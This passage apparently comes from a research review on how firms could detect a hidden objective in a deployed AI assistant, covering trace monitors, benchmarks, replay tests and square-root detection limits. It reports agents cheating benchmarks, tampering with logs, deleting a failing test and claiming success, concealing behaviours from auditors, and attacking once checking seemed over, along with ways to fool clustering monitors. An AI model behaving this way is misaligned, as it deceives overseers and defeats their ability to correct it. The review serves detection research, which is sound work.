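| Cyber and biology misuse | One harmful request split into six harmless-looking ones | About 120 or 600 |
| ImpossibleBench and TRACE | Coding agents cheating on their tasks | 10 to 100 |
| CUA-SHADE-Arena | Agents secretly sabotaging their tasks | 10 to 100 |

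In the last two rows, half of the collections contained no guilty traces. In the other half, at most 5% of the traces were guilty, or a single trace in the smallest collections.

The researchers measured average precision. They went down the ranked list of traces, noted at each guilty trace what share of the traces so far were guilty, and averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of 600 traces with six guilty ones would score about 0.02. In the biology collections of that size, a monitor that read one trace at a time scored nearly 0, while Meerkat scored 0.142 with the model Qwen3.5.

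This is a real improvement, but 0.142 is still low. A ranking that put the traces involved in a violation in places 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42 would score about the same, so an investigator would read about seven traces to find each one. The score also covers only collections that contain a violation. About 1 trace in 100 was involved in a violation, whereas the cloud assistant steers in 1 session in 1,000, and the firm would have to search a million sessions instead of 600.

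Meerkat's advantage was smaller on ImpossibleBench, where the single-trace monitor already worked fairly well. This makes sense because a cheating agent often leaves enough evidence in one trace. An agent given all the traces without clusters often failed, especially on larger collections, so the clustering seems important.

But the sorting can also be a weakness when related traces don't look similar. In a further test on ten of the large cyber collections, Meerkat scored 0.10 and a Bayesian monitor that also used evidence from several traces scored 0.11. The researchers then disguised the related traces so that the clustering model no longer treated them as similar, and Meerkat's score fell to 0.01. The cloud assistant's covert sessions might be scattered even without deliberate disguise, since one customer may ask about databases and another about video storage.

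More computation may improve detection. On one hard cyber collection, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. One run succeeded at the lowest level and five at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. However, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 14% of the time if effort made no difference. The researchers also counted a run as successful if its area under the curve exceeded 0.5, the level of random guessing, although the successful runs generally scored above 0.65.

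Meerkat also found cheating that nobody had planted. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a test in which AI agents complete tasks by typing commands, and its public leaderboard ranks combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model. The top submission had a pass rate of 81.8%. When Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat on 364 of its traces, they found that the scaffold was supplying the model with instruction files, and that on two tasks these files clearly contained the correct answers. They then replaced the result of every trace that referred to such a file with the result from the next-best submission that used the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put the submission in 14th place.

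The scaffold's developers were responsible for this, so it isn't a case of a model with a hidden objective. It is also weak evidence for combining traces, because anyone who read the right individual traces could see the answers. Meerkat also found cheating by the models themselves in 16 of 464 successful runs on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. That was about four times as many cases as earlier audits had found, but this cheating was probably visible in individual traces too. These results show that an AI investigator can usefully search large collections of traces that people would be unlikely to read in full.

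Meerkat joins traces with other traces, and these experiments did not include independent measurements of resource use or any user outcomes. The cloud assistant's firm could use a similar system to gather sessions in which the assistant praised one supplier, but it would have to check separately whether those sessions also used more tokens than expected or led to higher bills.

### Comparing groups of agents without a list of faults

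Meerkat requires the auditor to state a rule, and an AI judge may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described to it. In a coding test reported in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), some agents looked up the official solution in the project's saved history instead of working it out. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the fault.

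Hodoscope instead looks for actions that are much more common in one group of agents than in others, and leaves a person to decide whether they are wrong. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. The method has four main steps:

1. Split each trace into single actions, such as one command.
2. Have an AI model summarise the purpose of each action without the details of the particular project.
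3. Place the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. At each point on the map, subtract the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of this group's actions.

A large positive difference marks an action distinctive to the group. Zhong and colleagues compared models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the test's designers have removed from a project. One cluster, distinctive to the model MiniMax-M2.5, contained actions that recovered the original code from the project's history. After the researchers reported this flaw in the test and its maintainers fixed it, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

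Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the published scores are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that each of these models' scores fell by two tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could explain a drop that small, so the evidence is much clearer for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the others.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

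| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

This is 6 to 23 times less reading. The flaw in Commit0 was easy to find, though, since a reviewer reading at random would have found it after about six actions. Even in the SWE-bench data, about 2% of the suspect model's actions belonged to the relevant cluster. The experiments don't show whether Hodoscope would work for an aim that affects 1 session in 1,000.

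Hodoscope also needs a comparison group that behaves differently. The cloud assistant's firm could compare its model with another company's model on the same requests, and a cluster of actions, such as opening the favoured supplier's price list first, might stand out. Comparing copies of its own model with each other would mostly fail, as it would with Facade, because they all share the objective. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that models also differ for harmless reasons, so a person would still have to judge each cluster.

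### False alarms and ordinary misbehaviour

Many monitors look accurate in tests that contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless traces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces about 6,200 synthetic transcripts for testing misuse monitors. The transcripts cover harmful requests that a user has split into parts, and malicious instructions that an agent encounters in an email or other outside text. The best monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones very well, with areas under the curve of 0.95 or more on both problems.

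The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. At that threshold, one of the better monitors caught 94% of the split-up requests. With the same rates on a million of the cloud assistant's sessions, the monitor would catch about 940 of the 1,000 covert ones but also flag nearly 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

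Pramod and colleagues then tested the monitors on transcripts that matched harmful ones up to the agent's first harmful action, where the agent instead refused. A monitor that judges the agent's actions should not flag these transcripts, but most of the ten models used as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of them, several times the 10% limit. This suggests that the monitors were reacting partly to the subject of the conversation. The cloud assistant's firm could have a similar problem if its monitor flagged conversations whenever a customer asked about the favoured supplier, even when the assistant gave balanced advice.

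In the split-request transcripts, a single AI model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, so false alarm rates in real traffic could be quite different. The finding about refusals is still useful because the matched transcripts rule out many other explanations. A firm could make similar pairs for its own monitor, where the same customer request gets biased advice in one transcript and fair advice in the other.

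Real agents also misbehave in ways unrelated to a particular hidden objective. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. An AI judge looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new system, then reported that it had finished converting the tests. The judge called a case severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

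| Severe misbehaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

At the rate found in the public sessions, a million sessions would include about 19,000 severe cases of weakened monitoring, or 19 for each covert session in the running example. A broad search for agents acting against users' wishes would probably find these cases first. A search for one supplier's products would avoid most of them, but the firm would have to suspect that supplier already.

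Transluce's rates are much lower than those in the other column, and luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because they come from more than 3,600 sessions for each behaviour. The two groups could have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents differently. Whatever the reason, a firm can't safely take its baseline from somebody else's sessions. Zhang also warns against comparing models within the data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

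### Faint evidence in the outputs alone

A single stream is sometimes enough to detect a faint signal, if the baseline is good. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) considers an attacker who has taken over a server running an AI model. The attacker could leak the model's weights by hiding pieces of them in the wording of ordinary responses. The model's owner can check for this by running the same prompts on a trusted server and comparing the results.

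Small numerical differences between computers can change a word without any attack, so the comparison isn't exact. Across four models, 41% to 87% of innocent responses contained at least one mismatch. An alarm for any mismatch would be useless, so the researchers set several thresholds of suspiciousness and measured how often mismatches above each one occurred in innocent responses. They then used an e-process to combine evidence across successive responses, and limited its chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

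When the attacker had limited knowledge of how the server chose its words, the test raised an alarm in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 responses. It did much worse when the attacker knew more. In 6 of 12 such settings, it never raised an alarm within 250 responses. It always did in only 3 of the 12. The attacks it missed generally leaked information slowly.

The test raised no false alarms on innocent responses, which is encouraging. But the researchers created their 1,000 runs per setting by drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of responses, so the runs are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate deployments would be.

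The cloud assistant's firm couldn't use the same check to find a hidden objective. The trusted server would run the same weights and give the same biased recommendations, so the results would match. The method works for stolen weights because the owner knows almost exactly what the model should have written, but to detect biased advice, the firm would need to know what an honest model would have written.

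Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) approximated such a baseline in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* by asking each model for advice before giving it a goal. In one example, a customer with very little money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

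One study collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained detectors to recognise when an assistant was exploiting a customer's situation to push an option. Using the reply alone, the best detectors were right 79% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of exploitative and non-exploitative replies. If they were equally accurate on both and only 1 reply in 1,000 was exploitative, about 1 in 270 flagged replies would actually be exploitative.

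It was harder to tell whether the company running the assistant had given it a goal or the model had promoted the option without being told to. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained only on open goals scored 53%, where guessing scores 50%. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. Detectors can therefore get better at recognising hidden goals, but this required examples of different ways to pursue one, which the cloud assistant's firm would not have at first.

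### A covert aim measured in several streams

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For 1,422 of them, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other participants used the same chatbot without the instruction.

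After eight weeks, the covert instruction had shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from chance, was 1.36 points, so the true shift could easily be zero or 3 points. One openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

The study's own variance shows how many people it would take to detect a shift of 1 point. For 80% power at a false positive rate of 5%, counting errors in both directions, the shift has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The final survey had 2,566 respondents, so

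n ≈ 2,566 × (2.80 × 1.36 / 1)² ≈ 37,000 people.

At the stricter rate of 0.001 used for the cloud assistant, the number of people needed roughly doubles to 73,000. These figures assume a true shift of 1 point. If the shift were 2 points, a quarter as many people would be enough.

The researchers also measured other things that a company might record. The same calculation gives very different numbers for each.

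| Measurement | Difference between the groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side | 1.21 per person | About 55 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.128 standard deviations | 2,100 |
| Three-question score for attitudes to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 5,600 |
| Support for the $1,500 payment, yes or no | 1 percentage point | 37,000 |

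The covert aim was therefore far easier to see in the chatbot's outputs than in its effect on users. The formula is unreliable for samples as small as 55, but the difference is so large that a few hundred people would certainly have been enough. The choice of measurement also matters within one stream. A score based on three questions with five possible answers needs about one-seventh as many people as a yes-or-no answer, because it records smaller changes.

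Outputs have an even greater advantage over user outcomes if the chatbot targets few people. If it had argued covertly with only 1 user in 1,000, the average opinion would have shifted by 0.001 points. Detecting this shift would take a million times as many people, or 37 billion. By our calculation, the extra conversations about basic income would still be detectable with roughly 300,000 people. Average user outcomes alone therefore cannot feasibly be used to detect a rare hidden objective if its effect on each user is this small.

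However, the researchers knew which subject to check and which side the chatbot was on. A firm without this knowledge would have to check many subjects and correct for the number it checked. It also wouldn't have a randomly chosen comparison group that used an honest version of the same chatbot.

Participants who used the covert chatbot sent about as many messages as the other participants and trusted their chatbot about as much, but they were somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A firm that monitored only usage would probably have noticed nothing during the eight weeks.

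Velez and colleagues also matched each person's conversations with their survey answers to test whether the two were connected. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. A firm that joined outputs to outcomes to check whether people who heard more arguments changed their minds more would probably have found no such pattern, even though the chatbot had a covert aim.

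Timing may be part of the reason. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on attitudes was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. For openings within seven days of the survey, it was 0.059. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data and warn against treating it as causal. Still, the effect of a brief argument might fade within days, and a firm that measured outcomes months later would then miss it. Financial effects can last longer, because a customer who has signed a contract with the wrong supplier keeps paying.

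### Two real investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Two employees of METR, an AI research institute, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board.

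*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that roughly 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used the board between July 7 and July 13. They worked together on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheating, and they tried to tamper with logs. They were therefore pursuing an aim that OpenAI had not given them, but they shared that aim and left plenty of evidence of it.

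*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that METR found about 700 attacking agents, when only one or two were previously thought to be involved. It also reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, or nearly 60 per agent. The board connected agents whose work was otherwise separate, so it could serve as a join key. Someone who read a single agent's trace might have learned that it was cheating, but not that hundreds of others were involved.

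METR published its independent report on August 26, about six weeks after the period it studied, but OpenAI knew of the incident earlier. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* reproduces METR's scope statement, which excludes OpenAI's own investigation process. The case is therefore good evidence that investigators can reconstruct coordination from records afterwards, but weak evidence about how quickly routine monitoring would detect it.

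In the second case, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes many separate actions that Claude took on real websites when it should not have. These include submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It named none of the organisations involved and gave less detail than usual, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

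Discovery could be slow. In one case in July, Claude submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police criticised the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anyone who read the right trace would notice an action like this, so the difficulty was probably finding that trace among many others. For an earlier review of its cybersecurity testing, Anthropic went through more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). At two minutes per record, one person would need about 4,700 hours.

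In both cases, investigators were looking for actions that were clearly wrong once found. Each of the cloud assistant's recommendations, however, might be defensible, so even reading all of its traces might not show whether it has a hidden objective. In October 2026, OpenAI described a layered approach to monitoring, in which several kinds of check supplement one another.

### Models with planted behaviours

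To measure how well a detector finds hidden objectives, researchers need models whose objectives they know. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of such models, for this purpose. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, self-promotion and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

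In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, the investigator identified more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, but the tool helped much less on models trained with demonstrations.

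Extra evidence didn't always help. With a tool that gave the investigator summaries of 50 conversations an automated auditor had held with the model, the success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The summaries helped the investigator identify one behaviour, deferring too readily to users, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But for a behaviour connected with animal welfare, successes fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes ignored a useful tool, failed to separate its signal from noise, or didn't form the right hypothesis from the evidence. An investigator with four joined streams could have the same difficulties.

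AuditBench's models would be useful for testing joined records, but the existing conversations would not be enough. Researchers would also have to give the models realistic work with tools, record their use of computing power independently, and follow what happened to real or simulated users. They would need versions without the planted behaviour as a baseline. The planted behaviour might be weaker in such work, because Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed it with scenarios designed to bring it out.

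None of the experiments described here joins activity logs, resource use, outputs and user outcomes to look for a planted objective. AgentSight joins an agent's messages to operating-system events, but in its main security test the harmful aim came from a web page. Velez and colleagues matched outputs to outcomes, but their chatbot's aim came from a written instruction, and matching the two streams added little evidence. These studies have not measured how much the remaining streams would add for a model with its own objective.

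## How could a joined signal be traced to an objective?

Suppose the cloud assistant's firm has searched its joined records and corrected for the number of tests. It has also confirmed on held-out sessions that favourable mentions of a supplier and tokens spent reading that supplier's documents are both high in the same sessions more often than expected. The assistant might be trying to win contracts for the supplier, but the firm has several other explanations to consider first.

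### Rival explanations

Customers may already prefer the supplier and ask about it by name, which gives even an honest assistant more to read and more to say. The supplier may have published better documents. The search software may have started listing the supplier's documents first after an update. The assistant may also have learned from texts that often praised the supplier, which could leave it with a bias that serves no objective.

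| Explanation | Would an unrelated model show the pattern on the same requests? | What should weaken the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' preferences | Yes | Counting only requests that name no supplier |
| Better documents | Yes, if it reads them | Giving all suppliers equally detailed documents |
| Software update | Yes, if it uses the same software | Reversing the update |
| Training-data bias | Only if its training data had a similar skew | Retraining on more balanced data |
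| Hidden objective | Only if it has the same objective | Removing any chance of winning a contract |

The firm can check some of these predictions in its existing records. For instance, a software update should change the pattern on a particular date. A negative control, such as a similar supplier that nobody suspects, would help identify causes that affect both suppliers. But customers' preferences are hard to measure fully, and random assignment accounts for them even when the firm has no record of them.

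### Sending random sessions to another model

Suppose the firm randomly sends half of its next million sessions to an earlier version of the assistant that it believes is honest. In each half, it counts the sessions in which mentions and tokens are both more than 2 standard deviations above normal. If the current assistant steers 1 session in 1,000, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Current assistant | Earlier version |
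|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Both measures high by chance | 259 | 259 |
| Both measures high because of steering | 125 | 0 |
| Total | 384 | 259 |

The gap is 125 sessions, with a standard error of √(384 + 259), or about 25. That gives a z-score of 4.9, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million trials. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 75 to 175. Since 1 covert session in 4 exceeds both thresholds, this implies 300 to 700 covert sessions in the assistant's half.

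Customers who ask for the supplier by name would now raise both counts. If they added 125 cases to each half, the totals would be 509 and 384. The gap would still be 125, and the z-score would fall only to 4.2. Better documents and a change in the search software would also affect both halves, if both versions use them.

For 80% power at a false positive rate of 0.001, this design needs about 640,000 sessions, compared with about 140,000 if the firm already knew the honest rate exactly. The firm should probably assign whole customers instead of single sessions, because an assistant's saved memories can carry its influence from one session to the next. Assigning by customer would increase the number of sessions needed, because the sessions would be less independent.

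A clear gap would tell the firm that something about the current model causes the pattern. It could still be a bias.

### Finding a clean reference

The calculation assumes that the earlier version does not steer sessions. If it steers 1 session in 2,000, the expected gap falls from 125 to about 62, and the firm needs roughly four times as many sessions. If it steers as often as the current assistant, the expected gap is zero, and comparing more sessions will not reveal the objective. The assistant's own past sessions and copies of the current model fail as references for the same reason.

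A model from another company is less likely to have the same objective. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used such models for comparison in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, which tested whether models write code that favours services from companies connected with the model's maker, a question very close to the cloud example. They tested ten models connected with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and compared them with three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known connection to the services in the test.

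The models wrote code for 20 kinds of task, such as passing messages between programs, for which several companies offer comparable services. For each connected model, the researchers calculated the share of its code that used its own company's services, then subtracted the three reference models' average share for that company. If Amazon's services are popular, for example, all the models should use them often, and the subtraction removes that effect.

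Six of the ten connected models had a statistically significant preference for their own company's services, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built ten-file projects as agents, the largest gap was 39.2 points. The significant preferences stayed positive with each of the three reference models.

These gaps are good evidence of a preference specific to the connected models, but not of an aim. The preference could come from a company's training data, which may contain a lot of code that uses its own services. In the strongest case, when an agent chose its own company's service in the first file, that company's services also appeared in 90.3% of later files on unrelated tasks. An agent with a commercial aim might do this, but so might one that tends to keep a project consistent.

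Catal and colleagues don't assume that their reference models are neutral. Unrelated models can share a bias, perhaps because they learned from similar public code. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its answers to speech-recognition tasks, although DeepSeek is a separate company. If a firm used DeepSeek-V2.5 as the reference to check whether its own model favoured Google for speech recognition, a model that always chose Google would look nearly normal.

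Several reference models help show how much honest models vary. Suppose the firm runs 500,000 sessions through each of three outside models and counts 259, 300 and 340 sessions with both measures high. The assistant's 384 is still the highest count, but if honest models' counts follow a bell curve, a fourth honest model would be at least that far above the average of the other three about 11% of the time. The z-score of 4.9 did not account for this variation between models.

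The best reference would be the same model trained without whatever introduced the objective. To train it, the firm would need to know which part of the original training to leave out, and an investigation at this stage probably wouldn't have established that.

### Replaying the same tasks

The firm can learn a lot more from each session by running the same request through both models. It could start with the 384 sessions that the comparison flagged for the assistant. About 125 of them involve steering, and most of the others probably scored high by chance.

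If the steering depends on the request, the 125 covert sessions will again average 2 standard deviations above normal when the firm replays them through the assistant. The other 259 will fall back to about normal because their high readings were due to chance. The average for all 384 will be about 125/384 × 2 = 0.65 standard deviations above normal with the assistant, and about zero with an honest reference. That gap has a z-score of about 9, so 768 replays, 384 through each, would provide stronger evidence than the original million sessions. Requests that make any assistant read and praise more would raise both averages equally, leaving the gap unchanged.

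If the assistant steers at random, perhaps in 1% of suitable sessions, most replays will look normal. It might also detect a replay and behave well, as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests. For each replay, the firm would have to restore the documents and prices from the original date. Conversations are harder to replay than single requests, because once the two models give different answers, the customer's recorded replies no longer fit one of them.

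One way around this is to copy a session's history and run two continuations from the same point. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, did this with an AI agent that handled simulated banking tasks. The experiment ran two continuations, in random order, from each of 48 recorded histories. Both continuations had the same four tasks, but only one included an attack, which hid malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned.

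The agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack on, and in none of the 191 tasks it completed with the attack off. One other task with the attack off timed out. Even if that task counts as a violation, the attack caused an average of 1.98 extra violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

The design is convincing because only the attack differed between the two continuations. Singh knew where the attack was and could turn it off. The cloud assistant's firm can't turn off an objective it hasn't located, so it has to use another model as the honest continuation, despite the problems that causes.

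### Changing what the model could gain

A model that acts on an aim should behave differently when the aim becomes impossible. The firm could test this by adding a sentence to stored requests saying that the customer has already signed a three-year contract with another supplier. An assistant that steers customers in order to win contracts would then have little to gain from steering, while a simple bias towards the favoured supplier might continue.

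An honest assistant might also discuss suppliers less with a customer who has already signed, so the firm would need to run both versions of each request through the reference model too. For the 384 flagged sessions, that makes 1,536 runs across the two models. If the steering recurs in replays and stops completely when there is no contract to win, the change in the gap between the models would have a z-score of about 6.4.

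The firm could also block one way of steering and check whether another appears. For example, its software could add every rival's discount to the comparison automatically. An assistant that had been leaving discounts out to favour its supplier might then start describing the supplier more warmly. If a bias toward short answers had caused the omissions by accident, adding the discounts wouldn't lead to this change. This is one of the better uses for joined records, because the new behaviour might appear in a different stream from the original.

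Singh tested how a language model with a known harmful aim responds to changing opportunities. Before each task, the model decided whether to attack an agent. An evaluator checked the early tasks and then stopped. The model wasn't told when checking stopped, but before each task it received a hint that was right 80% of the time. Its average estimate of the chance that checking had ended was 7% during the checked tasks and 74% afterwards. It attacked in 84% of the tasks where its estimate was at least 50%, and in 8% of the others.

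With these hints, the model caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random coin flips, a difference of 0.67 (interval 0.25 to 1.07). If all the outcomes that Singh couldn't score are counted in the least favourable way, the difference shrinks to 0.28 and the interval includes zero, so the shift in the model's decisions is clearer than the increase in harm. Singh had also given the model its aim in advance, so the experiment shows how a model with a known aim can respond to opportunity but doesn't test how reliably such a response identifies an unknown aim.

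Biases can also respond strongly to circumstances. Zhang and colleagues tested models on a set of requests selected to include many where the models had previously replaced the user's chosen service. The models replaced it in about 30% of cases on average. This fell to about 10% when the researchers told them to use the service specified in the code, and rose to about 44% when they asked the models to answer fairly and objectively. It would be hard to infer an aim from these two changes together, although the fall alone might look like a model behaving better under scrutiny.

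If the assistant's behavior doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the firm may have guessed the wrong objective. For example, an assistant whose objective is to give the supplier a good reputation might keep praising it to customers who can't switch.

### Questioning and inspecting the model

The firm could ask the assistant whether it favours the supplier. An admission would be worth investigating, especially if it included details the firm could check, but a denial would be only weak evidence that the assistant doesn't favour the supplier. When Sheshadri and colleagues first trained models to have hidden behaviours for AuditBench, the models often admitted them when asked. Further training made such admissions much rarer, though the models kept the behaviours.

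Inspecting a model's internal calculations might reveal its objective without relying on its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator five tools for this, including one that used another AI model to describe in words what the tested model's internal activity represented. The five tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. A tool that adjusted the tested model's internal activity to make the model more honest reduced the success rate across all the models from 35.5% to 22.3%.

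The cloud assistant's firm would have an advantage over that investigator, because its records already point to one supplier. The firm could compare the assistant's internal activity when it reads about this supplier with its activity when it reads about similar ones. But a difference might only mean that the assistant has learned more about the supplier or represents it more favourably. To identify an objective, the firm would need evidence that the assistant represents the supplier's success as a goal and uses that representation when choosing what to say. AuditBench tests an easier problem, which is whether an investigator can name a planted behaviour.

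Even together, these tests may fail to distinguish an aim from a stable bias. Suppose the assistant praises the supplier only when a contract is available, and more strongly when the contract is large. It may be trying to win contracts, or it could have learned the pattern from the supplier's sales documents. People write such documents for customers who are about to buy, and put more effort into them for large contracts. If both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation the firm can create, collecting more sessions won't show which is right.

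Whether the assistant has a bias or an aim still matters in new situations. Correcting the training data will probably reduce a bias, but a model with an aim might find another way to pursue it. The firm may have good reason to fix or withdraw the assistant before it knows which is present, since customers are getting bad advice either way.

### The square-root limit

All these tests start from a pattern that the firm has already found, and an objective that the assistant acts on rarely enough won't produce one. The correlation test used earlier reaches 80% power at about 980 covert sessions out of 1 million, or about 9,800 out of 100 million. With more sessions, the detectable share falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the assistant can steer ten times as many customers before the test becomes reliable.

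A better test can lower both numbers, but it can't remove the square root. Suppose each session is covert with probability ε, independently of the others. For any test of n sessions with a false positive rate of α, a standard result gives

power ≤ α + ½ × √((1 + ε²C)ⁿ − 1),

where C measures how much covert sessions differ from ordinary ones. If two independent measures both follow bell curves and shift by 2 standard deviations, C = e⁸ − 1, or about 2,980. With an average of 5 covert sessions in a million and α = 0.001, no test of these two measures can have more than about 14% power. The same limit applies to 50 covert sessions in 100 million. In general, multiplying the data by 100 lets 10 times as many covert sessions stay below any given limit on power.

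The same relationship appears in research on hidden messages. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* studies a sender who spreads a secret message across many innocent-looking files, and an opponent who pools weak evidence from all of them. The amount the sender can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of files. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments in which the results for four detection methods closely followed this law.

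Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a similar law for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender wants to reach a receiver without a watcher noticing that anything is being sent. The watcher knows the statistical properties of the background noise and of the sender's signals, but not the secret code that the sender and receiver share.

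If the noise has an average power of 1 unit per reading, its total over a million readings typically varies by about 1,400 units, so a sender who adds 140 units in total is hard to detect. Over 100 million readings, the noise varies by about 14,000 units, so the sender can add 1,400 if they are spread across all the readings. When the power per reading is this low, the number of bits that get through is proportional to the total power, so both grow with the square root of the number of readings. Bash and colleagues proved that a sender who tries to exceed this rate will eventually either be detected or fail to get the message through.

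A covert assistant resembles the sender, except that it doesn't need anyone to decode a message because it benefits directly from each customer it steers. The law also implies that a firm that knows the baseline and keeps collecting sessions will eventually detect an assistant that always steers 1 session in 1,000. To stay hidden, the assistant would have to steer a smaller and smaller share of sessions as the total grew.

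Extra telemetry streams lower the limit on how much a sender can hide, but they don't change how that limit grows with the number of readings. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) gave the watcher all the information it could physically obtain, including timing and calibration data, and let it subtract its best estimate of all the public signals. The amount the sender could hide was proportional to the remaining noise variance, but it still grew with the square root of the number of readings.

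In the cloud example, session length could explain 64% of the ordinary variance in reading tokens. If the firm subtracts that part and the remainder is unrelated to mentions in ordinary sessions, the correlation test needs about 590 covert sessions in a million instead of 980, or about 5,900 in 100 million instead of 9,800.

An uncertain baseline is worse for detection. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that a sender can transmit at a constant rate without detection if the watcher doesn't know the noise level exactly. The firm is in this position if its uncertainty about the innocent correlation is as large as the effect of the steering, as in the earlier example of the imperfect control supplier. A clean baseline can therefore be more useful than another stream or another 100 million sessions.

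### A model that waits until testing ends

The square-root limit applies even if the assistant steers at random and ignores the firm. Singh proved a different limit for an adversary that adapts to its evaluator. The evaluator watches a system until there is enough evidence to certify that harmful events are rare. The adversary behaves exactly like an honest system until that point, then starts causing harm.

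The proof depends on four assumptions:

- Until certification, everything that the evaluator can observe has the same probabilities as it would for an honest system.
- The adversary learns of the certificate before its next action.
- The evaluator can't withdraw the certificate and doesn't inspect the system afterwards.
- The adversary can still act after certification.

Under these assumptions, the evaluator certifies the adversary's system exactly as often, and as early, as an honest one. If an honest system passes with a probability of at least 1 − γ and then runs for H unchecked sessions, the adversary can cause an expected excess of at least

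H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

harmful events, where v is the rate of harmful events when the adversary is active and p is the rate for an honest system.

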